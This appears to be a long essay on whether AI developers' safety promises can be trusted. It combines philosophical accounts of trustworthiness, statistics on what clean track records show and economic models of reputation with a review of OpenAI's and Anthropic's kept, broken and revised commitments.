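Jones now holds a trust-responsive view, as do the philosophers Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit. On this view, someone is trustworthy if they treat other people's reliance on them to do something as a compelling reason to do it. They may ultimately act from duty, affection or something else, but they can't be indifferent or bear ill will, because an indifferent party would not see that reliance as a reason.

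The trusted party therefore has to know that someone is relying on it, and McGeer and Pettit say that the truster must make this clear. Suppose a government tells the developer that it has delayed a new law because of the promise to halt. It would be some evidence of responsiveness if the developer then consulted the government before changing the promise, and evidence against if it quietly rewrote the promise on its website. A company also needs someone whose job is to hear about such reliance and tell whoever decides about training, or the reliance will never affect what the company does.

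Pettit adds that people can be expected to respond to trust because it shows that you think well of them, and people like to be well thought of. This could work on a company that values its reputation, though perhaps only for conduct that others can see. But on many accounts of trust, a person who consciously uses someone's vanity to get results is no longer trusting them.

Hawley objects that views of this type do not adequately explain when it is appropriate to expect something of someone. Suppose a start-up builds its business on the assumption that the developer will never sell a competing product, and tells the developer so. The developer knows that the start-up is counting on it, but does not seem to owe the start-up anything. The public does have a claim on the developer when it has promised to halt, but that claim seems to come mainly from the promise. Festenstein also doubts that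 responsiveness is necessary. He can trust a tennis opponent to play fair even if she cares nothing for his interests and wants only to humiliate him.

### Honesty, competence and reliability

The philosopher Onora O'Neill proposes standards of trustworthiness, meant for corporations in general, that avoid the question of what goes on inside a company's "mind". *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), which she wrote with Bardrick, the head of Citi's British business, lists them as honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant tasks, and reliability in both. She wants people to judge these in specific matters and to aim for well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, since more trust is not always better. Bernie Madoff's investors, for example, trusted him too much, and he defrauded them of billions of dollars over almost two decades.

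The developer is honest if it meant its promise to halt when it made it, and if it reports its test results accurately. It also has to be competent enough to find the dangerous ability in its tests and to carry out the halt. A company may be unable to keep its word if nobody has clear authority to stop a training run. Judging reliability requires repeated observation, preferably including occasions when the results were unwelcome.

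O'Neill and Bardrick also strongly emphasize culture. O'Neill says some cultures support only compliance with the law, while in better ones people are willing to check whether others are meeting standards and to challenge them when they aren't. An outsider could learn something about a company's culture from what happened to the last employee who said a test was inadequate. Published documents are less helpful than they seem because, as O'Neill points out, many readers cannot understand or assess them.

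The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that theories that treat trust as an estimate of risk fail to separate trust from mere reliance. A critic could object to O'Neill's account in the same way. She has a partial answer, because one of her standards is honesty, which doesn't apply to things we merely rely on, such as clocks. But her standards do not settle whether a commitment was a good one to make. A developer might openly say that it will keep training until the chance of a catastrophe reaches one in a hundred, measure that chance competently and stop at the stated point every time. It would meet all her standards, and the people it put at risk could still reasonably refuse to trust it with their safety. O'Neill says that these are not the only standards that matter.

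### When the reason is sales

All four accounts require the developer to be able to do what it promised. They differ on its reasons for doing so and on what it owes people beyond the words of the promise. The table shows whether the developer would be trustworthy in this one matter under each account.

| What happens after the model crosses the threshold | Encapsulated interest | Hawley's commitment account | Trust-responsiveness | O'Neill's standards |
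|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer means to halt, but its test misses the danger | No | No | No | No |
| It halts only because breaking the promise would cost sales | Yes, towards customers it wants to keep | Yes | No | Yes, if it stays reliable when sales are not at stake |
| Training stops because the money happened to run out | No | Yes, on this occasion | No | No |
| It uses a published exception and carries on | Probably not | Yes | Only if it gave people's reliance real weight | Yes, if it was honest and clear about the exception |

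Bennett would change two of Hawley's answers. He describes a friend who promises to meet him at the pub and forgets her promise to him, but turns up because she made the same promise to someone else in the group. He could have relied on her to be there, but her arrival is no evidence that she is trustworthy. He therefore amends the commitment account to require that the commitment itself move the person to act. On the amended account, neither a developer that runs out of money nor one that halts only to protect its sales has shown itself trustworthy.

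His closest parallel to the sales case is a political party that carries out its manifesto because it fears a public backlash. Voters get the policies they wanted, but he thinks they lack something valuable, the confidence that the party believes in those policies. He also says that someone who dislikes the profit motive could, without trusting drug companies, happily rely on them to develop a Covid vaccine quickly because profit would drive them.

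A developer may halt for the sake of sales or because it takes its promise seriously, and the difference matters if the market changes. If customers came to prefer the most capable model and stopped caring how the developer trained it, the first kind of developer would have no reason to keep its promise, but the second still would. Outsiders can seldom tell which kind they are dealing with while honesty is profitable. They learn more when keeping a promise costs the company money. Until that has happened, they would be prudent to regard their confidence as reliance rather than trust, and to watch whether keeping the promise still helps sales.

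### Trusting a company in the hope of improving it

People sometimes propose to trust a company first, in the hope that this will make it trustworthy. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust and disagree about whether it can be rational. Some think trust can be justified by its usefulness, as when an emergency room patient trusts the doctors because it keeps her calm in a situation she can't control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pamela Hieronymi rejects this for trust in the full sense, which she thinks always includes a belief that the other party is trustworthy. The benefits of a belief do not make it true, just as a traveller's need to cross a bridge is no evidence that it will hold. She thinks therapeutic trust falls short of full trust, and that a teenager whose parents lend him the car to encourage him to be responsible could fairly complain that they lack confidence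 in him.

McGeer thinks almost the opposite, that trust is most substantial when it goes beyond the available evidence. Her reason is that the truster's hope can have a "galvanizing effect" on how the people being trusted see themselves. If they are likely to respond well, the trust is rational because they are likely to prove trustworthy.

McGeer's argument therefore supports trust only when the other party is likely to respond, not whenever trust would be useful. So on either view, someone who hopes to improve a developer by trusting it should have grounds for expecting it to respond. Without such grounds, they may only be hoping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lending £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts. The lender may feel optimistic about this loan even though she stopped trusting the borrower years ago. A government that accepts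 a new promise from a developer that has broken several may be in the same position.

McGeer's mechanism also applies poorly to a company because it works through a person's picture of herself. An engineer who hears that ministers are counting on her test may well take more care over it, but she can leave, or an executive can overrule her. Hawley notes that groups can give their members incentives to put loyalty to the group above being trustworthy to outsiders, so outsiders' confidence might make staff prouder of the company but no franker about it. To show that trust had improved the company itself, we would want to see it make a sacrifice that nobody had forced on it, such as paying for better tests or making its promise harder to withdraw.

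Trust of this kind makes most sense where a failure would do little harm and be noticed quickly. A regulator might let a developer choose how to run a minor test, then give it more or less freedom next time depending on what it did. The promise to halt training is a bad starting point, because the developer may have to keep it only once and outsiders might never learn that the developer had broken it.

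## How much does a clean track record show?

A company that has kept its word so far gives outsiders two reasons to trust it. Its record is evidence of how it behaves, just as ten years without an accident are evidence of how someone drives. The company also has a reason to keep behaving well, because its record brings in business, some of which it would lose if customers caught it cheating. A company can have one without the other, such as a spotless record it no longer needs, or a strong reason to behave well but no record yet. The figures for AI developers below are all illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

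### Counting clean releases

Suppose a developer has released twenty models, none of which has caused serious harm, and that each release independently had the same unknown chance, p, of causing it. The chance of n clean releases is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 50%, twenty clean releases would happen about once in a million tries, so the record practically rules out a rate that high. If p were 5%, they would happen 36% of the time, so a rate of 5% remains quite possible.

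Statisticians commonly define the 95% upper bound on the failure rate as the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. For a failure rate p and n trials, this means (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), noting that some surgeons were claiming whole series of operations without a death or even a complication.

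Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for more than 30 cases, so the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/20), is better for twenty releases. It gives an upper bound of 14%, which means a developer that fails about one time in seven could have this record. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 clean releases in a row, or about 250 years at one a month.

Forecasting whether the next release will fail takes a different calculation from the bound. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees n clean releases, should put the chance that the next one fails at 1/(n + 2). After twenty clean releases that is about 4.5%, which would still be alarming if the failure were a catastrophe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be conservative can backfire when the numbers go into later decisions. It recommends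 starting from everything one knows, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". An insurer setting a premium should follow this advice, and might start with a lower figure for a developer known to test thoroughly, or a higher one if models were becoming more dangerous. But anyone who wants to know which failure rates the record alone can exclude still needs the bound.

### Failures too rare for testing

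Engineers faced this difficulty long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software was safe enough to fly an airliner. The usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

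The best result a test can give is that the software runs without failing at all. If failures arrive at a constant rate and the tester starts with no opinion about that rate, then after T clean hours the chance of a further t clean hours is T/(T + t). A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and one chance in ten of running for another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion clean hours, the tester must already have observed a billion, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

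Finding and fixing faults helps less as the test goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, increasing testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

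An AI developer could reply that its models run on many machines at once. If 100 million people each used a model for an hour a day, it would reach a billion hours in ten days. That helps with failures any user might meet, such as wrong advice about a common medicine. It helps much less with weapons, because almost all of those hours would come from people who never tried to make one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that such predictions work only if future conditions resemble the ones observed, and someone searching for a gap in a model's safeguards does not resemble the average user. The billion hours also come after the model is released, so they can't inform the decision to release it.

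A developer's earlier successes add only a little confidence in its next system. If a method of development has worked n times out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, far below the reliability an airliner needs. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good track record and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. To have even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure after testing it for only 1,000, someone must more or less believe that it will before the test begins.

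Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe from its next model at one in a million. Twenty clean releases, or even two hundred, could not support that estimate. The developer would need some other basis for it, such as an understanding of why the model cannot cause a catastrophe.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could then demonstrate such extreme reliability for complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a later international safety standard, also recognises how hard this is to show by testing. One solution is to avoid depending on extreme reliability. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, for instance, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate protection as well. A government could likewise plan for a developer's safeguards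 to fail occasionally, and also screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

Whether a company has an accident depends partly on luck. It usually has more control over whether it keeps a promise, so its record of keeping promises is better evidence of its character. The strength of that evidence depends on how a worse company would have behaved in the same situation.

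Suppose a developer is either trustworthy or an opportunist, and outsiders think the two equally likely. A trustworthy developer keeps 95% of its promises and breaks the rest through error. An opportunist keeps a promise only when doing so suits it, which is 80% of the time for promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing test results that make the company look good.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, outsiders multiply their odds that the developer is trustworthy by the ratio of these two percentages. One kept promise multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the chance of trustworthiness from 50% to only 54%. Ten kept promises multiply the odds by that ratio ten times, or by about 5.6, which raises the chance from 50% to 85%.

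Suppose the developer promised to delay a model if a safety test was unfinished, and a rival is about to release one. A trustworthy developer would keep this promise 95% of the time, and an opportunist perhaps 20%. If the developer keeps it, the odds that it is trustworthy are multiplied by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which raises the probability from 50% to 83%. Keeping ten easy promises would raise it only slightly more.

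| What outsiders have seen | Chance the developer is trustworthy, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One cheap promise kept | 54% | 12% |
| Ten cheap promises kept | 85% | 38% |
| One costly promise kept | 83% | 35% |
| Ten cheap promises kept, then a costly one kept | 96% | 75% |
| Ten cheap promises kept, then a costly one broken | 26% | 4% |

A sceptic who starts from 10% can look at the same ten kept promises as everyone else and reasonably remain unconvinced. The last row also shows how quickly a long record of easy promises can lose its value when the developer breaks one that was hard to keep, because the broken promise is stronger evidence than the ten kept ones.

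Even 85% overstates how much ten easy promises show, because it treats them as separate pieces of evidence. The opportunist may have kept all ten for a single reason, such as having no rival close enough to tempt it. In that case, the ten count as little more than one, and the chance stays near 54%. The result also depends heavily on the guess that an opportunist would keep easy promises 80% of the time. If the rate were 94%, keeping ten would raise the chance only from 50% to 53%. Outsiders can rarely settle on such a number, but they can usually judge whether an unscrupulous company would have had any reason to break a particular promise.

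### What can spoil the inference

The calculation above assumes that the next model resembles the last ones, but developers build new models to do more. Suppose that only the two latest of the twenty releases were capable enough to help anyone make a weapon. The other eighteen would have been harmless in this respect however careless the developer was, so they aren't evidence that it was careful. With two clean releases instead of twenty, the upper bound on the failure rate is 78%.

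Littlewood and Strigini found that software engineers had no accepted way to measure how similar two products were. They asked, for example, whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that controls it throughout the flight. In other kinds of engineering, designers can build trust by making small changes and leaving each version in service long enough to collect a convincing record. Even this is unreliable with software, because a small repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

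Outsiders may also not hear about every failure. If they learn of half, the 14% bound applies only to known failures, and the bound on all failures is about 28%. If they learn of only one in ten, the record can't rule out any failure rate, because a developer whose every release had failed would still have a 12% chance of looking clean after twenty. Misuse by a careful criminal, or a dangerous ability that nobody has yet tried to use, could easily go unnoticed.

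A developer writes much of its own track record, so a series of reported successes can be evidence against it. Suppose outsiders have only the developer's word on whether it kept its promises. A trustworthy developer admits the 5% that it broke, while an opportunist claims to have kept them all. Ten claims of success would then be more typical of the opportunist, and would lower the chance that the developer is trustworthy from 50% to 37%. One admission of a broken promise would be better evidence of honesty than any number of claimed successes. Real opportunists do admit to a few failures, especially those about to come out anyway, so an admission is the strongest evidence when outsiders probably wouldn't have found out otherwise.

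A developer can also choose promises that nobody could catch it breaking, such as a vague promise to "test carefully". Such promises make its track record longer without adding evidence that it can be trusted.

Finally, a company's leaders and owners can change while its name and record stay the same. For example, outsiders might think a developer is 85% likely to be trustworthy because it has kept ten easy promises. If somebody then buys the developer, there is an even chance that its good conduct depended on the old leadership, and outsiders know nothing about the new leadership, the figure should fall to about 67%. The record can still count for something after the sale, because rules, habits and staff may survive it, and the new owner may want to protect the name it has paid for. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), an online summary of a chapter by the economist David Kreps, credits him with separating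 a firm's identity from the entity behind it, so that a reputation can last longer.

### Reputation as something to lose

Hardin's idea that people are trustworthy when they want a relationship to continue can be written as a calculation. Suppose outsiders' trust is worth v dollars a year to a developer, and breaking a promise would bring a one-off gain of g dollars. Outsiders would find out with probability d, and would then never trust the developer again. The developer values a dollar a year from now at δ dollars today, where δ is less than 1.

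Being trusted next year is worth δv today, the year after that δ²v, and so on. Call the total S. It consists of next year's δv plus everything later, which is the same endless series a year further away and so is worth δS. Solving S = δv + δS gives S = δv/(1 − δ). The developer loses this amount only if outsiders find out, so its expected loss from cheating is d times S. It has a selfish reason to keep faith as long as

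g ≤ d × δ × v / (1 − δ).

If v is 10 million dollars, δ is 0.9 and d is 0.5, the developer will give up a gain of as much as 45 million dollars to keep its good name. If δ falls to 0.6, the limit is only 7.5 million. If δ stays at 0.9 but outsiders would find out only one time in ten (d = 0.1), the limit is 9 million. An outside check that raises d can therefore improve a developer's conduct even if the check never finds anything.

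δ can fall even if the company's managers remain just as patient, because it also covers the chance that the relationship will end, for instance if the company fails or stops needing anyone's trust. If a developer with a δ of 0.9 came to expect a one-in-three chance of such an ending each year, it would behave as if its δ were 0.6.

The value of being trusted, v, is easy to overestimate because it can be much smaller than the value of the developer's sales. If customers would keep paying after a scandal because they cannot do without the model, their trust adds little to v. The formula also leaves out the public's losses, so a developer with a limit of 45 million would break its promise for a gain of 50 million, even if that exposed other people to losses of billions.

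Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that competition can also leave a firm with too little to lose by cheating. They imagined a market without courts, in which managers care only about wealth and customers cannot judge a product's quality until they have bought it. If a firm cheats one customer, all the others hear of it and leave. This does not keep firms honest in a fully competitive market, because the price there only just covers the cost of making a good product. An honest firm expects no extra profit from its future customers, so it loses nothing by driving them away and earns more by selling a bad product once at the full price.

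Honesty is profitable only if the price is high enough that the firm would lose more in future sales by cheating than it would gain. Klein and Leffler call the extra amount customers pay "protection money". They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who noted that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workmen of equal skill because people trusted them with precious metals. A firm can also put up a kind of collateral by spending money on things that would be worthless if its customers left, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop.

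On this reasoning, a price war between AI developers would weaken their incentive to keep promises. Their huge spending on computers strengthens that incentive less than its size suggests, because a disgraced developer could rent out its computers. Rapid growth also strengthens the incentive, because a firm that expects more customers next year has more to lose than one of the same size that doesn't.

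Klein and Leffler's model fits hamburgers better than AI safety, because it assumes that customers discover a product's quality by using it and all share what they learn. Somebody who uses a chatbot every day for a year learns almost nothing about how thoroughly its developer looked for dangerous abilities. A developer may therefore be unlikely to get caught breaking the promises that matter most to the public.

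### Good conduct by an opportunist

A clean record is harder to interpret because an opportunist also has an incentive to keep a good name. Economists worked this out with a model of a chain store that has branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both sides. One would expect it to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

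But Reinhard Selten showed that, by simple logic, the store never fights. In the last town, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. The rival in the town before knows this, and knows that a fight there wouldn't change what happens in the last town, so it also enters safely. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a very small doubt reverses this result. If rivals think there is one chance in a thousand that the store enjoys price wars, an ordinary store has a reason to pretend that it does. A rival that would gain as much if the store gives way as it would lose if the store fights will enter only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the store will give way. If the store then fights, the suspicion that it enjoys fighting at least doubles. One in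 a thousand can double only about ten times before it becomes a certainty, so a rival stays out when more than ten towns are still to come.

In the early towns, both kinds of store would fight any rival, so watching a store fight there doesn't show which kind it is. The ordinary store begins to give way only in the last few towns, and once it does, it loses its reputation.

Kreps and Wilson wrote about a reputation for ruthlessness, but they say the same analysis applies to a firm's reputation for the quality of its product. If we replace fighting with keeping a promise, an opportunist will keep even expensive promises while it still has a long future to protect. This complicates the earlier figure of 20% for costly promises. Suppose an opportunistic developer would spend up to 45 million dollars to protect its reputation. It would keep a promise that cost 30 million, just as a trustworthy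 developer would, so the sacrifice would look impressive but show nothing about the developer's character. Only a trustworthy developer would keep a promise that cost 60 million.

When a developer has strong incentives to behave well, good conduct is more likely, but it is weaker evidence of how the developer would behave without them. That may not matter to someone deciding whether to use its model this year, since the developer will probably behave well whether it is principled or only protecting its reputation. But anyone who wants to know how it will act under much greater temptation has to look for cases where it gave up more than its reputation was worth in order to behave well. Such cases may be very rare, and to recognise one, outsiders would need to know roughly how much the developer gave up and how much its reputation was worth.

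Outsiders in the model also never forgive a lapse, which Kreps and Wilson admit is part of why reputation is so powerful there. Real outsiders have reason to be more forgiving, because even a trustworthy company makes mistakes. But if they forgive too readily, an opportunist can pass off a broken promise as a mistake, which weakens the incentive to keep promises. Kreps and Wilson also suspect that one could get almost any result from such a game by choosing the initial doubt cleverly. Their model shows how a reputation can work, but it can't show how strong any real company's reputation is.

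### A decisive lead as a final round

An AI developer might reach the equivalent of the last town in the chain-store game by gaining a technological lead so large that rivals could not catch up, customers could not go elsewhere and governments could not easily restrain it. It would then have little need for anyone's trust. In the formula, v would shrink towards zero, and so would the largest gain the developer would give up to keep its word. But the gain from breaking a promise might be greater than ever, for example if the developer had promised to stop training just before the model that would secure the lead.

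If everyone knew the date of this final round, Selten's reasoning would apply long before it arrived. Klein and Leffler reach the same conclusion about a firm whose last period of business is publicly known. Customers expect it to cheat in that period, so it has no reputation to protect in the period before, and the same logic removes the guarantee from every earlier period. They add that this need not happen if customers know the firm will close eventually but can't name a date by which it must have closed. Some customers will then be cheated in a firm's last period, but honesty can still be profitable until then.

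The uncertain case fits AI better, because nobody knows when a developer will gain a decisive lead, or whether one ever will. A developer that thinks such a lead is possible but distant still has reason to keep its promises. That incentive weakens as the lead seems more likely, just as it weakened when δ fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers suffer when they cannot tell that a firm is in its last period, and the public could be caught in the same way. An AI developer trains and tests a model before anyone outside can use it, so it could learn that it had entered its last period while outsiders still expected more to follow. Its unbroken record would not help them tell, because an opportunist would have kept its record just as clean up to that point.

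There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would be so decisive. Even a developer far ahead of its rivals would need electricity, chips and staff, and a government could cut off the first two. A developer that overestimated its lead and broke its promises would suffer for the mistake. The formula also covers only selfish reasons to keep a promise, and a trustworthy developer would keep its word even with nothing left to gain. Even so, outsiders are better placed to ask a developer for expensive or binding commitments while it still needs their trust than after it has pulled ahead.

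## What record have AI developers built so far?

AI developers have made so many promises that a writer can make their record look flattering or damning by choosing which ones to include. A fairer way to judge OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI is to ask, for every promise, whether the company kept it and what it gave up to do so.

Here a promise counts as kept if public evidence shows that the company did what it said on time, and as broken if the company failed to do so while the promise was still in force. Before a promise comes due, a company may also revise it openly, by announcing and explaining the change, or drop it quietly, by leaving it out of the next version of the document. Many promises can't be placed in any of these categories because outsiders can't see what the company did.

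### What the scoring studies measured

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model. Nine more companies signed later, but xAI was not among them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published itself by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. OpenAI met 25 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The average was 16, and Apple came last with four.

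The order of the top companies means little, because one indicator separates OpenAI from Anthropic and the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public proof that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it, and the companies had mostly not promised to provide such proof. Meta scored zero on protecting model weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic met two of the three indicators, but a company could protect its weights well without saying so publicly.

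Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell those models. Several met the commitment on marking AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned its point on protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fewer companies met the indicators that required them to give something up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

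The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how good a company's safety practices are, whether or not the company promised them. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, weighting each indicator as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

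| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Safety Index grade, July 2026 | Previous grade | Safety framework promised at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 of 30 | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Published; mostly in operation, by its own account |
| OpenAI | 25 of 30 | C (2.28) | C+ | Published; partly in operation |
| Google | 23 of 30 | C (2.01) | C | Published; partly in operation |
| Meta | 20 of 30 | D+ (1.32) | D | Published; listed as mostly in operation |
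| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | D | Published; partly in operation |

The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Its grades also partly reflect its own views. A company gains credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company that disagrees with the statement loses credit even if it keeps all its promises. The evidence stops in early June, so the grades don't cover later events that summer.

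The last column of the table refers to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed to these in May 2024, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks. A later list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still named six signatories without one, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. All five companies considered here have published frameworks, but publishing a document is one of the easier things a company can promise.

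Each Seoul signatory also agreed to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Honouring this promise could be very expensive. Outsiders can't tell whether any company has done so, since each sets its own thresholds and does most of the measuring.

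### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made one of the few promises with a number in it. In July 2023, its *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Computing power is what AI companies most need for building products, so keeping this promise would have left OpenAI with less of it for that work.

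Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never come close to receiving 20%. They said that it got far less in the quarterly budget and that senior staff routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

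The company could defend itself on the wording. It had promised the computing power to the problem, not to the team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. The four-year period also runs until July 2027. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth.

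This defence is weak. Saving the computing power for later doesn't fit well with refusing the team's requests and then closing the team. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become easier to keep as the company bought more. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much computing power it has used on the problem. Unless it does, I think it probably broke the promise, based on matching accounts from several people whom readers cannot identify.

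They had a reason to stay anonymous, because departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI and could lose their shares if they refused or later broke it. Silence kept for this reason fails Baier's test. After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hadn't known about the provision. He also said that the company had never taken anyone's shares back and that it would change the agreement.

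### Reports that arrived late

In 2025 several companies failed to publish safety documents when they released models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later, arguing that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

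Google and OpenAI had signed the White House commitments, which included public reporting on capabilities and safety. OpenAI's excuse has some support in the text of the commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the best existing model. Google's excuse is weaker, because people were already using its model, and a report on a model's dangers is most useful before people start using it.

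xAI was also late with its safety framework. It had only a draft ready for the summit in February 2025, and the finished version is dated 20 August. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that nothing in it connects crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing a model, so they called its thresholds effectively non-binding.

None of this is known to have done much harm. But publishing a report that is already written takes little effort, and finishing one on time delays a release by at most a few weeks. If a company misses such a deadline when a rival is close, outsiders get some idea of how it would treat a promise that was harder to keep.

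### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. It met one of these requirements in May 2025, when it activated stricter protections, called ASL-3, for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable.

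On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. It remained committed to the ASL-3 protections regardless of what its rivals do, but turned many of the stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange it promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a published list of safety goals it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It published the first Risk Report in February and another in August, so it has kept to that schedule so far.

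Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic adds that governments have acted slowly and that a single company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

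Critics can answer that Anthropic had seen much of this coming. By its own account, it recognised in 2023 that it would probably find the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and it hoped that governments would help by the time it needed them. A pledge to pause if the safeguards aren't ready is meant for this situation, so it is strange to treat unachievable safeguards as a reason for cancelling the pledge.

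In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund give the best case for the change. They were critical at first but came to view it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind less careful rivals, kept the pledge and used an escape clause, or dropped the pledge openly. The clause already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think dropping the pledge openly was best, because the clause would have tempted the company to play down how much risk it was adding. The old policy had a similar fault, since Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would force a pause.

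They also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused. If they were right, outsiders lost a promise that had never been worth much. But many outsiders had believed it, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, also concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself, though he points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. By O'Neill's standard of honesty in commitments, Anthropic did well to explain itself in 2026, but less well in letting that impression stand for two years.

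Anthropic had agreed in the Seoul commitments not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its own thresholds, and Freshfields lists no exception for companies with careless rivals. Rewriting its own policy doesn't release a company from a promise it made to governments, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the Seoul promise.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. One of its reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. If every company may relax its requirements when a rival does, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all of them.

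### When should a policy change?

The companies are right that safety policies have to change. In 2023 people mostly used language models for chat. By 2026 models could browse the web, write and run programs, and work for long periods without supervision. A company still following its 2023 policy would be testing for the wrong dangers.

Anthropic has revised its policy often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic was very open about most of the revisions, publishing marked-up copies that showed what had changed. Still, a government or rival planning around the policy in the spring of 2026 would have had to read a new version roughly every month.

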